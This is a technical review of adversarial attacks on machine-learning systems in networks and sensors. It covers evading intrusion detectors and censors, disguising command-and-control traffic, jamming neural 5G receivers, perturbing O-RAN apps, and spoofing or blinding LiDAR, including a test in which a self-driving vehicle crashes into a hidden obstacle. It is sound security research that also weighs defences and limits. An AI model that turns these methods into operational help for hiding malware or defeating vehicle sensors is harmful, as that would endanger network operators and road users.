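NetMasquerade uses two neural networks. The larger one, Traffic-BERT, learns what normal traffic looks like by filling in missing packet sizes and delays in more than a million flows from an internet backbone. The smaller one learns to choose, at each step, a delay to change in a malicious flow or a place to insert a dummy packet. Traffic-BERT then supplies values that would be normal there. The original packets keep their sizes and contents.

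The smaller network's reward for each edit is

$$r = r_E + \beta\, r_D + \gamma\, r_M$$

Here r_E is the increase in the share of the flow's original packets that get through. r_D is −1 for every edit, which discourages unnecessary changes, and r_M accounts for any loss of the attack's effect, such as a flood that becomes too slow. The constants β and γ weight these two terms. In the experiments, NetMasquerade made at most ten edits per flow.

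Liu and colleagues replayed 12 kinds of recorded attack against six detectors. NetMasquerade's average success rate ranged from 91.8% against Kitsune to 98.8% against Whisper. Randomly changing the same number of delays succeeded only 11% to 22% of the time, depending on the detector. But randomly changing delays and injecting packets succeeded 39% to 53% of the time, so these detectors were fairly easy to disrupt even without a learned attack.

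NetMasquerade also needed few probes. Against the NetBeacon detector, it reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. Wrong feedback on 5% of probes lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points on average.

These results depend on the detector dropping traffic, which lets the attacker infer its decisions. A monitor that lets everything through and alerts an analyst would give the attacker much less to learn from. Liu and colleagues point out that the method also assumes the detector doesn't change during the probing.

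### Shaping packets before the rest have arrived

Most of these methods edit a recorded flow, so the padding for the first packet can depend on the thirtieth. Wu and colleagues' NetGuise system provides a direct measure of how much access to later packets helps.

It aims to get blocked traffic past a censor by making that traffic look like it comes from a particular permitted application. The user runs a proxy, which sends the traffic through a tunnel to a cooperating relay beyond the censor. Each end can pad or delay the packets it sends, but neither can shrink, split, reorder, insert or delete any. By default, padding can add at most 30% to the number of bytes, and delays can add at most 50% to the duration.

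NetGuise begins by picking an example of the permitted application that the blocked flow could come to resemble through additions alone. A transformer then compares the two and outputs a number o_t for each packet t, which determines the padding:

$$\Delta s_t = \sigma(o_t) \cdot \min\{M - s_t,\; B_t\}$$

Here s_t is the packet's size, M the maximum size and B_t the remaining padding budget. The function σ converts o_t into a fraction between 0 and 1. For the flow of 120, 80 and 1,400 bytes, the budget is 480 bytes, so the mean packet size could reach 693 bytes but not 700. A fraction of 0.5 would add 240 bytes to the first packet and 120 to the second. The third could then gain at most 100 bytes. A similar rule controls the delays.

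Wu and colleagues trained NetGuise on surrogates and never queried the target classifiers. They tested it on VANT, a dataset of traffic inside encrypted tunnels, and UTMobileNet, which contains traffic from mobile apps. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method and what it could see | VANT, chosen application | VANT, any wrong answer | UTMobileNet, chosen application | UTMobileNet, any wrong answer |
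|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise, all 30 opening packets | 82.0 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 89.7 |
| NetGuise, only packets so far | 33.2 | 56.3 | 5.6 | 41.9 |
| BAP, without seeing later packets | 15.5 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 30.2 |

The first row is an upper bound that a live system couldn't normally reach. The proxy would have to hold back the opening packets until it had seen all 30, but many of those packets are replies to earlier ones, so the connection would stall. The other rows, which average over classifiers that decide after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 packets, are much closer to real use.

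On UTMobileNet, imitation nearly stopped working once NetGuise no longer had access to upcoming packets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how much the opening packets of mobile connections vary. BAP, which adds the same learned pattern to all traffic, did slightly better than NetGuise there when the classifier waited for 20 or 30 packets.

The classifier's owner can also retrain it on disguised traffic. When Wu and colleagues retrained both sides for four rounds on VANT, NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round and 43.5% after four. The best competing method ended at 17.8%. But this test again gave NetGuise access to the whole opening, and nobody has shown how much of the 33.2% would remain after retraining.

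Waiting for more packets helped the classifier about as much as four rounds of retraining. NetGuise's success rate fell to 43.6% when the classifier used 50 packets and to 26.1% when it used 100. But NetGuise changed only the first 30 packets, so a version that also shaped later ones would presumably succeed more often.

A classifier that used only packet directions, which NetGuise can't change, reduced the attack's success rate to 2.7%. But the classifier's F1 score on ordinary traffic also fell, from 97.2% to 41.5%.

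### Hiding an attack or protecting a user

A method that disguises blocked traffic can disguise malware traffic just as well. Wu and colleagues disguise command-and-control traffic, among other types, which includes the messages an operator uses to direct infected machines. They use it because it resembles the tunnels and proxies that censors look for. With all 30 packets visible, NetGuise made 85.8% of these flows look like video streaming.

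Someone avoiding censorship can install matching software at both ends, so the relay can strip out the padding. An attacker's victim won't cooperate, so NetMasquerade leaves the original packets intact and adds dummies that the victim's computer discards. The attacker usually has an easier target because any harmless label will do, while the censored user's traffic has to resemble an application that the censor allows. If the disguise fails, a botnet operator can try again from another machine, but a censored user may have revealed an attempt to get around the censor.

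People also want protection from observers who infer which website they are visiting or which devices they have at home, without blocking any traffic. Any wrong guess by the observer is enough to protect them. Acting packet by packet, NetGuise still left the observer correct about 44% of the time on VANT and 58% on UTMobileNet. In those tests the observer was identifying types of traffic and mobile apps. Wu and colleagues haven't tested NetGuise against website or device identification.

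Privacy tools also have to work on networks whose traffic their designers couldn't collect. Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise on mobile traffic after training it on other kinds of traffic. Even with the whole opening visible, it imitated the chosen application 48.5% of the time when trained on video traffic and 42.1% when trained on tunnel traffic.

Padding takes up capacity that other users may need. In a simulated network, disguising enough traffic to fill a link raised the load to 124% of capacity, and the link dropped 1.84% of packets.

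A censor can also check information that padding and delay don't affect. NetGuise leaves the opening message of the encrypted connection unchanged, and the list of encryption options in that message can identify the software that sent it. A flow with the packet sizes of a video service but the opening message of a different program would look suspicious. The relay's address might also already be on a blocklist.

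## Communication protocols: pilots, error-correcting codes, time windows and control messages

A communication protocol limits what an attacker can do, because receivers discard malformed packets and error-correcting codes repair small errors. But a protocol also makes parts of every transmission predictable, and an attacker can use those parts to plan an attack.

### Learned receivers in 5G

An ordinary 5G receiver first estimates the channel using pilots, which are symbols whose values are set in advance, and then uses that estimate to correct the data symbols. If a pilot sent with a phase of 0 degrees arrives at 30 degrees, the receiver estimates that the channel rotates signals by 30 degrees and rotates the nearby data symbols back by that amount.

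The receiver then estimates each transmitted bit as a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), whose sign gives the more likely value and whose magnitude gives the confidence. A magnitude of 0 means both values are equally likely, 2 means odds of about 7 to 1, and 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

An error-correcting code lets the receiver correct bits it guessed wrong. In the low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes that 5G uses for data, the transmitter adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If a group arrives as 1, 0, 0, at least one bit must be wrong, most likely the one with the lowest confidence. Many bits belong to several groups, so the decoder goes through the groups repeatedly and updates the bits' log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) each time.

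A neural receiver replaces the early stages of a conventional receiver with one network that turns the received signal into LLRs, and keeps the LDPC decoder. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) tested attacks on two such receivers in simulation: Sionna's NeuralReceiver, with 4.86 million parameters, and a reduced version of DeepRx, with 0.64 million. Each block carried 1,392 data bits encoded as 2,784 bits.

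### Why the standard attack did no better than noise

The obvious attack measures the error in the final decoded bits, then follows its gradient back through ten rounds of decoding and the neural network to the received signal. Saini and colleagues ran PGD this way for 100 steps. It did about as much damage as a one-step attack, and neither did much more than Gaussian noise of the same power. All three had almost no effect up to a PSR of −8 dB and corrupted nearly every block at 0 dB.

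This looks like robustness, but the gradient had almost disappeared on its way through the decoder. Within each group, the decoder combines the LLRs a and b of two bits into a message about a third:

$$a \boxplus b = 2\tanh^{-1}\big(\tanh(a/2)\,\tanh(b/2)\big)$$

The tanh function flattens out, or saturates, for large inputs. Raising a from 1 to 2 increases tanh(a/2) from 0.46 to 0.76, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.00006. Saini and colleagues found that the gradient's length for the NeuralReceiver was about 10⁻³ when they measured the error after the first decoding round and about 10⁻⁷ when they measured it after the fifth. For DeepRx, it was about 10⁻⁹ by the fourth round. PGD rescales the gradient at every step, so a small gradient isn't a problem in itself, but at these sizes rounding errors probably determine much of its direction.

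Saini and colleagues attribute the decay to saturation in this formula, but that may be only part of the explanation, because the inverse tanh offsets some of the flattening. The gradient of the loss they used also shrinks as the decoder grows more confident, whatever formula the decoder uses. In either case, the result is gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail because the gradient is useless, even though damaging perturbations exist.

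### Going around the decoder

Saini and colleagues found such perturbations with two other loss functions. One adds up the errors after each of the ten decoding rounds, so the early rounds, where the gradient is still strong, dominate the total. The other leaves the decoder out and attacks the LLRs that go into it:

$$L = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n}{n}, \qquad h_j = \max(m - c_j,\; 0)$$

Here n is the number of coded bits, m is the margin, which was set to 2, and c_j is the receiver's confidence in the true value of bit j. This confidence is the magnitude of the LLR, with a minus sign if the LLR indicates the wrong value. A bit with a confidence of 5 adds nothing to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 1.5, and one with −1 adds 3. The attack therefore skips bits that the receiver confidently gets right and works on the doubtful ones until there are more errors than the code can correct.

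With this loss, the NeuralReceiver lost half its blocks at a PSR of −10 dB. Causing the same damage took −5 dB with the loss summed over the decoding rounds, and −1.5 dB with noise, about seven times as much power as the LLR attack. DeepRx was slightly more robust, requiring another 1 to 3 dB for the same damage.

These figures come from a transfer test, in which Saini and colleagues designed a perturbation on one set of simulated channels and applied it to others. On the channels used in the design, both new attacks destroyed practically every block at every power level tested. At low power, the LLR attack transferred to new channels much better than the other attack. At −12 dB, the NeuralReceiver still lost 23% of its blocks under the LLR attack, compared with 0.014% under the attack that used the other loss function.

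The pilots probably explain this. The attacker did not know where they were, but the LLR perturbations concentrated on the time steps that carry them. Pilots stay in the same places whatever the channel conditions, and an error in one spreads to all the data that depend on it.

The simulated signal was a grid of 14 time steps by 128 frequencies. As a rough calculation, suppose pilots filled two of the 14 steps. If an attack with an overall PSR of −10 dB put all its power into those two steps, its power there would be 70% of the signal's, enough to rotate a pilot by up to 57 degrees. The data used QPSK, whose four symbols are 90 degrees apart, so a simple receiver would mistake each symbol for its neighbour if its phase correction were off by more than 45 degrees.

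Nobody has yet shown this attack over the air. Saini and colleagues added the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect timing. A real jammer's signal would first pass through the jammer's own channel. Kim and colleagues found that the rotation this channel introduces can ruin an attack on modulation classifiers. The transfer test varied only the legitimate transmitter's channel. Saini and colleagues therefore describe their result as a weakness of the receiver model rather than an attack that someone could carry out by radio.

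### Transmitters and receivers that learn together

Some researchers replace both ends of the link with neural networks, forming an autoencoder. An encoder turns each message into a signal, a decoder turns the received signal back into a message, and the two learn together to minimise errors. Their signals come from training rather than a published modulation scheme, but stay fixed once training ends.

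Suppose the encoder has learned to send one message as (1, 1, 1, 1) and another as (1, 1, −1, −1). Only the last two numbers distinguish them. An attacker who knows this can concentrate all their power on those two, while random noise wastes about half of its power on the first two. Sadeghi and Larsson showed in 2019 that an attacker doesn't need to know which message is being sent, and that such an attack can be more destructive than ordinary jamming.

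In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated four attackers, each aiming a beam at a different receiver. Each beam also leaks towards the other three receivers, and the combined leakage could reveal the attackers. One neural network therefore sets each attacker's transmit power based on the receivers' locations. A second, the generator of a GAN, produces the perturbation from random numbers and the attacker's estimate of its channel. The GAN's discriminator is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones.

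Of the six methods that Jiang and colleagues compared, theirs caused the most decoding failures within the power limit and left the received waveform closest to the clean one. Its perturbations took 0.57 seconds to generate, compared with 24 seconds to an hour for three methods that compute gradients repeatedly.

Jiang and colleagues call these attacks undetectable in their title, but they measured only the distance between the clean and attacked waveforms and didn't test a detector. A real receiver has no clean copy to compare with, but it could still notice a rise in decoding errors, which a successful attack causes by definition. Adding the power control to the generator caused more failures but made the attack less stealthy, because the attacked waveform was further from the clean one. It is also unclear how the generator learns to attack, since the published training objective rewards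 it for resembling a clean signal and has no explicit term for making the decoder fail.

These systems aren't in commercial use. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, describe many prototypes of a related design, in which a neural network compresses data and prepares it for transmission in one step. They list security problems that developers must solve before commercial use, including the difficulty of applying ordinary encryption to signals that vary continuously with the data.

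### Moving packets across a time window

Many intrusion detection systems compute traffic statistics over time windows of equal length, so a packet's effect on the detector depends on which window it falls in. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) exploit this in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* with their Phantom State Attack. The attacker changes only when packets are sent, and doesn't need to query the detector or have examples of normal traffic.

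For each packet, the attack finds the nearest window boundary and the smallest shift that would carry the packet over it. It makes the shift only if this fits within the budget

$$\beta_f = \min(\sigma_f,\; \Delta_{\max})$$

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the gaps between packets in flow f and Δ_max is a general limit. A flow with irregular timing therefore allows larger shifts than a steady one. The attack also adds some random extra delay from whatever remains of the budget.

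Suppose a detector uses one-second windows, and a flow has six 100-byte packets at 0.20, 0.25, 0.55, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.96 seconds. The gaps between packets have a standard deviation of about 0.13 seconds, which exceeds the general limit of 0.10 seconds, so the delay budget is 0.10 seconds. The last two packets are 0.08 and 0.04 seconds from the window boundary. Delaying them by 0.09 and 0.06 seconds moves them to 1.01 and 1.02 seconds, in the next window. The other four packets are too far from the boundary to reach the next window within the budget.

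| | First window, before | First window, after | Second window, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Bytes | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Time from first packet to last | 0.76 s | 0.40 s | 0.01 s |
| Average gap | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.01 s |

A detector that had learned to associate this kind of attack with five or more packets per window might now miss it in both windows, even though the same six packets arrived in the same order.

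Ennaji and colleagues tested the method with two-second windows on recorded traffic from two industrial datasets, by changing the packets' timestamps and recomputing the statistics. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a general limit of one second, counting only windows that the detector had flagged before the attack:

| Dataset and type of traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
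|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79.4 | 91.4 | 81.1 |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7 | 61.4 | 7.0 |
| DataSense, malware | 10.4 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

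Denial-of-service traffic was among the most affected categories in DataSense and among the least affected in ToN-IoT. The DataSense traffic is a slow variety that ties up a server by holding many connections open with occasional packets. Each flow spans many windows with only a few packets in each, so moving one or two packets changes the statistics a lot. Scanning and password-guessing traffic in ToN-IoT was also nearly unaffected, at about 1% or less. The adversarial attack often moved packets in these ToN-IoT categories too, but the detectors' decisions stayed the same.

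The high DataSense figures may overstate the attack's success, because the attack can empty a sparse window by moving its packets into a neighbouring one. The empty window can count as a success even though the detector may still catch the packets in the neighbouring window. The experiments also don't show whether a live attack would still work with delays of up to a second.

Ennaji and colleagues ran four timing monitors against the attack on ToN-IoT backdoor traffic. The monitor for unusual gaps between packets missed the attack more than 91% of the time. This was almost guaranteed, because its threshold depends on the same standard deviation that limits the attack's shifts. A check on window consistency did no better. A clock-drift monitor, which compares arrival times with expected ones, was more useful. It missed 92.2% of the attacked traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds,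 but only 34.3% when the limit was one second. An attacker therefore has to choose between small shifts that usually go unnoticed and large ones that hide more of the traffic from the main detector.

A comparison attack, which queried the detector and directly edited its features, hid more of the backdoor traffic. But it needed 29,120 queries, which an operator who logs queries would probably notice.

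### Harmless messages that raise alarms

An attacker can also wear down a monitoring team by making innocent traffic look malicious. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, do this with MQTT, a protocol in which sensors publish readings to a server that forwards them to subscribers. Each message has a payload containing the reading and a topic, such as a building, floor and sensor name.

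The attacker controls one sensor that the network already trusts. The sensor keeps sending real readings, but the attacker adds up to three spaces to the topic name and many more to the payload. The protocol allows this padding and requires other fields to change with it, including the message length, the TCP segment length and the checksum, so the padding alters many of the detector's inputs at once. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the model.

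The protocol also rules out some alternatives, because a topic can't contain wildcard characters and the server accepts only topics that match the sensor's permissions. When Ahsan and Liu ran the attack in a laboratory with Mosquitto, a widely used MQTT server, it rejected topics outside the permitted pattern but accepted the padded messages.

They then passed 83,016 of these messages to four published intrusion detectors, all of which had correctly labelled the original dataset's MQTT messages as harmless. One detector labelled 80.19% of the 83,016 messages as attacks, and the other three labelled all of them that way. One of those three used no MQTT fields, so the changes to the TCP fields were enough to cause its errors.

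All four detectors were trained on the same dataset, Edge-IIoTset. About a fifth of its harmless packets are MQTT, but none of its 14 attack types uses the protocol. The detectors may therefore have learned what that dataset's MQTT traffic looks like without learning what makes traffic harmful. In one of them, the TCP checksum was among the features that most influenced the wrong answers, although a checksum does not indicate intent. The original messages also came from different machines, so the new equipment may have caused some of the errors attributed to the padding. The tests used only unencrypted traffic, because encryption changes the packet structure that these detectors rely on.

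The effect on a security team is much less certain. Ahsan and Liu simulated analysts who could handle 120 alerts an hour and received between 115 and 119. Over a day, waiting times for genuine alerts rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours as the share of false alarms grew. The method section describes these times as totals over all genuine alerts, which would make the increase about three seconds per alert. But the simulation held the total number of alerts fixed, so false alarms replaced genuine ones instead of adding to the queue, whereas a real attacker could send far more false alarms.

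After retraining on padded messages, one detector recognised all of them, but its F1 score for port scans fell from 68% to zero. It correctly identified 19% of database attacks, down from 92%, and 89% of password attacks, up from 14%.

### Controllers in open radio access networks

In a conventional mobile network, one vendor supplies most of a base station as a closed system. An open radio access network (O-RAN) splits the base station into parts with published interfaces and adds controllers that run apps from other companies. Apps called xApps make decisions such as how to share radio capacity within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Slower apps, called rApps, take from a second to hours to make decisions such as which cells to switch off at night.

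Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, studied a malicious app that alters the data other apps read. O-RAN's security rules require signed apps, encrypted connections and access controls. But a signature verifies an app's source without showing what the app will do once it is running, and an operator may give an app write access to data it only needs to read.

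The main target was an xApp that detects jammers from uplink spectrograms. The malicious app recorded the target's inputs and outputs and used them to train a surrogate that agreed with it up to 99.6% of the time. Computing an FGSM perturbation for each spectrogram took 4 seconds on the most accurate surrogate, DenseNet, and 1.4 seconds on a lighter one, MobileNet. Both are too slow for an app that must respond within a second, and 87.5% and 64.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, would have gone through unaltered.

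The deadline therefore blocks one kind of attack, but not universal perturbations, which the attacker computes in advance and only has to add to the input. The strongest universal perturbation from DenseNet cut the xApp's accuracy to 37.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. At a fifth of that strength, accuracy was still 98.8%, so the attack needed a fairly large perturbation.

Gajjar and colleagues also measured the damage on an over-the-air LTE/5G testbed. Normally, when the xApp detects interference, the base station starts adjusting its modulation and error correction to the conditions. With the universal perturbation, the xApp missed the jammer, so the base station kept its settings fixed. More blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. FGSM perturbations computed one at a time had a weaker and less consistent effect, because the xApp often produced its output before the next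 perturbation was ready.

The slower rApps give an attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues attacked one that saves power by switching extra cells on and off based on how busy each cell is. PGD took almost 30 minutes to perturb 500 inputs, which might be fast enough for a few cells but not for thousands. A targeted universal perturbation took no extra time per input. It produced the attacker's chosen decision 68.8% of the time and some wrong decision 90% of the time. In a network emulator, switching off two of six extra cells at a busy hour pushed their users onto the remaining cells and visibly reduced throughput.

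These results assume that the malicious app has permission to write to the shared data. An app with that permission could also write plainly false values, so a subtle perturbation is useful only if something is checking the data. Gajjar and colleagues suggest such monitoring but leave it to future work.

Other O-RAN attacks use different data and entry points. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious app replaces letters in the names of control messages with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one. The names look the same to a person but no longer match when software compares their characters. A format check that allows only the standard's own message names would presumably stop this attack. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), the attack comes from an untrustworthy cell rather than a malicious app, and it targets an app that steers phones between cells.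 The survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) also lists spoofing and the interception of messages between the network's parts.

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) maps the published experiments onto O-RAN's architecture and finds that most concern the controllers and their apps, and very few concern the units that process the radio signals. Even for the apps, Gajjar and colleagues tested only classifiers. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning as the dominant way to build xApps that control the network. Such an app's decisions change the measurements it receives next, so an attack's effect could build up or fade over time, which tests on single inputs wouldn't reveal.

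## LiDAR, radar and motion sensors: false physical signals

Signal injection corrupts a sensor's data before any model runs. Some attacks only falsify the measurement. If the data contain a wall that isn't there, even a perfect object detector will report a wall. Other attacks also choose the false data to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, as PGD does with pixels, so that a few false readings have a large effect. Targeting the model matters most when the attacker's equipment is poor, and it became less important in LiDAR research as equipment improved.

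### False distances

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and t is the time between pulse and echo. To move a point by 10 metres, an attacker has to change t by 2 × 10 / 300,000,000 seconds, or 67 nanoseconds. For example, the echo from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from the attacker arrives after 133 nanoseconds, the sensor can record a surface at 20 metres instead. Each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 cm.

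In the first LiDAR attack, in 2015, the attacker's device picked up the sensor's pulses and sent them back late. This could create false objects, but never closer than the device. Later attackers made false objects appear closer by synchronising with the sensor. Older LiDARs scan in a fixed order, so an attacker who detects a few pulses can predict when the next ones will come and time false echoes to match them. The first such attack, in 2017, created only about ten false points.

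Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reproduced that attack on the Velodyne VLP-16, a common rotating sensor, and increased the number of false points to about 60. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so 60 are too few to imitate one convincingly. They therefore used full knowledge of the detection network to find a small pattern of points that it would detect as a vehicle.

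Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, largely removed the need for this. With a better-adjusted lens and more precise electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees, enough to form the shape of a whole car. The points were off by about 10 cm within one scan and 35 cm between scans. Defences that assume false objects are sparse or badly shaped may therefore fail against a well-built spoofing device.

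### Random timing and how attackers get around it

Many newer LiDARs fire each pulse at a slightly random moment, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. An attacker who can't predict when the pulse will fire can't choose the false distance, because a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 metres. Some sensors also use pulse coding, often called fingerprinting. They appear to send pulses in pairs with a random gap and accept only echoes with the same gap.

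Sato and colleagues measured how many false points they could inject into seven sensors. They synchronised with the two older ones and fired a million pulses a second at the others, without synchronising:

| LiDAR | Protection | False points | Share of points falsified in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 79.9% |
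| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 0.1% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 43.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse coding | 113 | 2.1% |

The OS1-32's share looks high only because the affected area was less than one degree wide. The attacker could add false points to the Horizon's data but couldn't arrange them because of its random timing. The attacker could form a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c has no random timing, but it fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance.

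Hiding an object takes much less control than creating a fake one. An earlier removal attack moved an object's points so close to the sensor that the sensor discarded them as unreliable, but this required synchronising with the sensor. Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal attack instead floods the sensor with pulses. At a million pulses per second, one arrives every microsecond, the time light takes to travel 150 metres and back. A sensor waiting for echoes from that distance will therefore receive an attack pulse during nearly every measurement. If that pulse is stronger than the real echo, the point moves to a random distance or disappears. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

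*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that the false points created by jamming are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the finished point cloud. This favours defences that work on the light signal before the sensor reduces it to points.

Pulse coding is such a defence, but enough attack pulses will match the code by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, estimate the chance of a match as

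$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

where T_α is the timing error that the sensor tolerates and T_A is the time between attack pulses. If the sensor tolerated 40 nanoseconds, pulses 1,000 nanoseconds apart would match 4% of the time, and pulses 40 nanoseconds apart would always match. Firing that fast overheats the laser, though, and its pulses become weaker than the real echoes.

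Sato and colleagues avoided the overheating by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. If that object lies within 20 degrees horizontally and vertically, the laser can stay off 97% of the time and fire more than 25 million pulses a second when it is on. The attacker needs to know roughly when the scan will pass the object, but not the timing of each pulse. In stationary tests on three LiDARs, this attack removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

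### Attacks on a moving car

The attacker must also aim at a moving sensor, and an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Sato and colleagues used an infrared camera to find the LiDAR by its laser light, and a motor to keep the attack beam on it. They tracked a car from 110 metres away as it approached at 60 km/h. The high-frequency attack hid the target at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance at that speed. The version that fires in bursts succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

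In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed to detect an SUV-sized obstacle and crashed into a mock car. Sato and colleagues ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, with a VLP-32c LiDAR, which lacks the protections of random timing and pulse coding. Together, the two tests make a crash at normal speed plausible, but no test has combined high speed, a protected sensor and self-driving software.

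### Adding a second code

Longer pulse codes would be harder to match by chance, but extra pulses raise the laser's average power, which could harm people's eyes, or force the sensor to accept a shorter range. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) keep two pulses but also vary their relative strength. For shot k, their chip accepts a pair of echoes only if

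$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

Here Δt_k is the time between the pulses the LiDAR sent, and r_k is the ratio of their strengths. Hats mark the measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance weakens both pulses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For example, pulses with strengths of 5 and 3 might return as 0.5 and 0.3. If an attacker floods the sensor with identical pulses, two of them may happen to have the right gap, but they still fail the test because their ratio is 1.

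Nonaka and colleagues tested the check on a pedestrian 40 metres away under the high-frequency attack. Distance measurements succeeded 73% of the time with the check and never without it. But they emulated the check afterwards, using two scans recorded at different laser strengths, so it has yet to be run live on the chip. They also didn't test the faster burst attack that defeated pulse coding. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would return the right gap and ratio, and they say such attacks would need another defence.

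### Making a vehicle lose its position

Many vehicles and robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Software lines up each new scan with a map or earlier scans, and the best fit gives the vehicle's position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places where this fit depends on a few surfaces. For example, the side walls of a long corridor determine a robot's position from left to right, but only the end wall determines how far along the corridor it is. An attacker who hides the end wall can therefore cause a large error.

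Their method calculates how strongly each point constrains the estimated position. Let J_i describe how the mismatch at point i changes when the estimate shifts or turns. Adding up all points gives the matrix

$$H = \sum_i J_i^{T} J_i$$

The eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, x_min, is the direction in which the whole scan constrains the position least. If x_i is the direction that point i constrains most, its importance is

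$$I_i = \lvert x_{\min} \cdot x_i \rvert$$

The direction x_min runs along the corridor, so points on the end wall score close to 1 and points on the side walls close to 0. The attacker surveys the route beforehand and picks a spot where the important points lie within the 80 degrees that one device can cover.

On a real vehicle, the removal attack caused average position errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in three localisation programs. Injecting a false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to reach the lane marking. Injection had done more damage than removal in simulation, but the real attack device could falsify only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers. The vehicle used only LiDAR to find its position, and the researchers had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which probably made the attack easier.

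This attack works mainly in open areas with few surfaces. In the successor, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked localisation in cities and indoors by injecting a false wall that moves towards or away from the vehicle. The localisation software can mistake the wall's movement for the vehicle's own. But it ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, which limits how far the wall can move between scans. With scans every 0.1 seconds and a limit of 1 metre, the wall can move at up to 10 metres per second. In simulation, the attack did the most damage at 9.8 metres per second with this limit, and at 4.9 metres per second with a limit of 0.5 metres.

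The moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of simulated attacks, compared with 22.8% for a stationary one. In a real indoor test, the rate was close to 100% for all three programs. That rate comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random seeds, not from 100 separate attacks. The test also used a VLP-16, the only sensor model on which Sato and colleagues could inject a chosen shape. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that random timing or pulse coding may limit the attack.

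They also propose a defence that checks consistency over time by comparing the speed and direction calculated from LiDAR with those from motion sensors or wheel rotation, which don't depend on the LiDAR's points. If the two differ too much, the vehicle stops using LiDAR to estimate its position until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the check caught 97% of the errors it was meant to detect. The settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route, and the check depends on the motion sensors being right.

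### Mirrors that emit nothing

A mirror can falsify a LiDAR scan without a laser or any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed mirrors so that pulses bounced onto another surface and returned the same way. The sensor assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it reports a distance of

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

A pulse first travels d_LM to reach the mirror and then another d_MS to reach the second surface. If these are 6 and 4 metres, a false object appears behind the mirror, 10 metres from the LiDAR.

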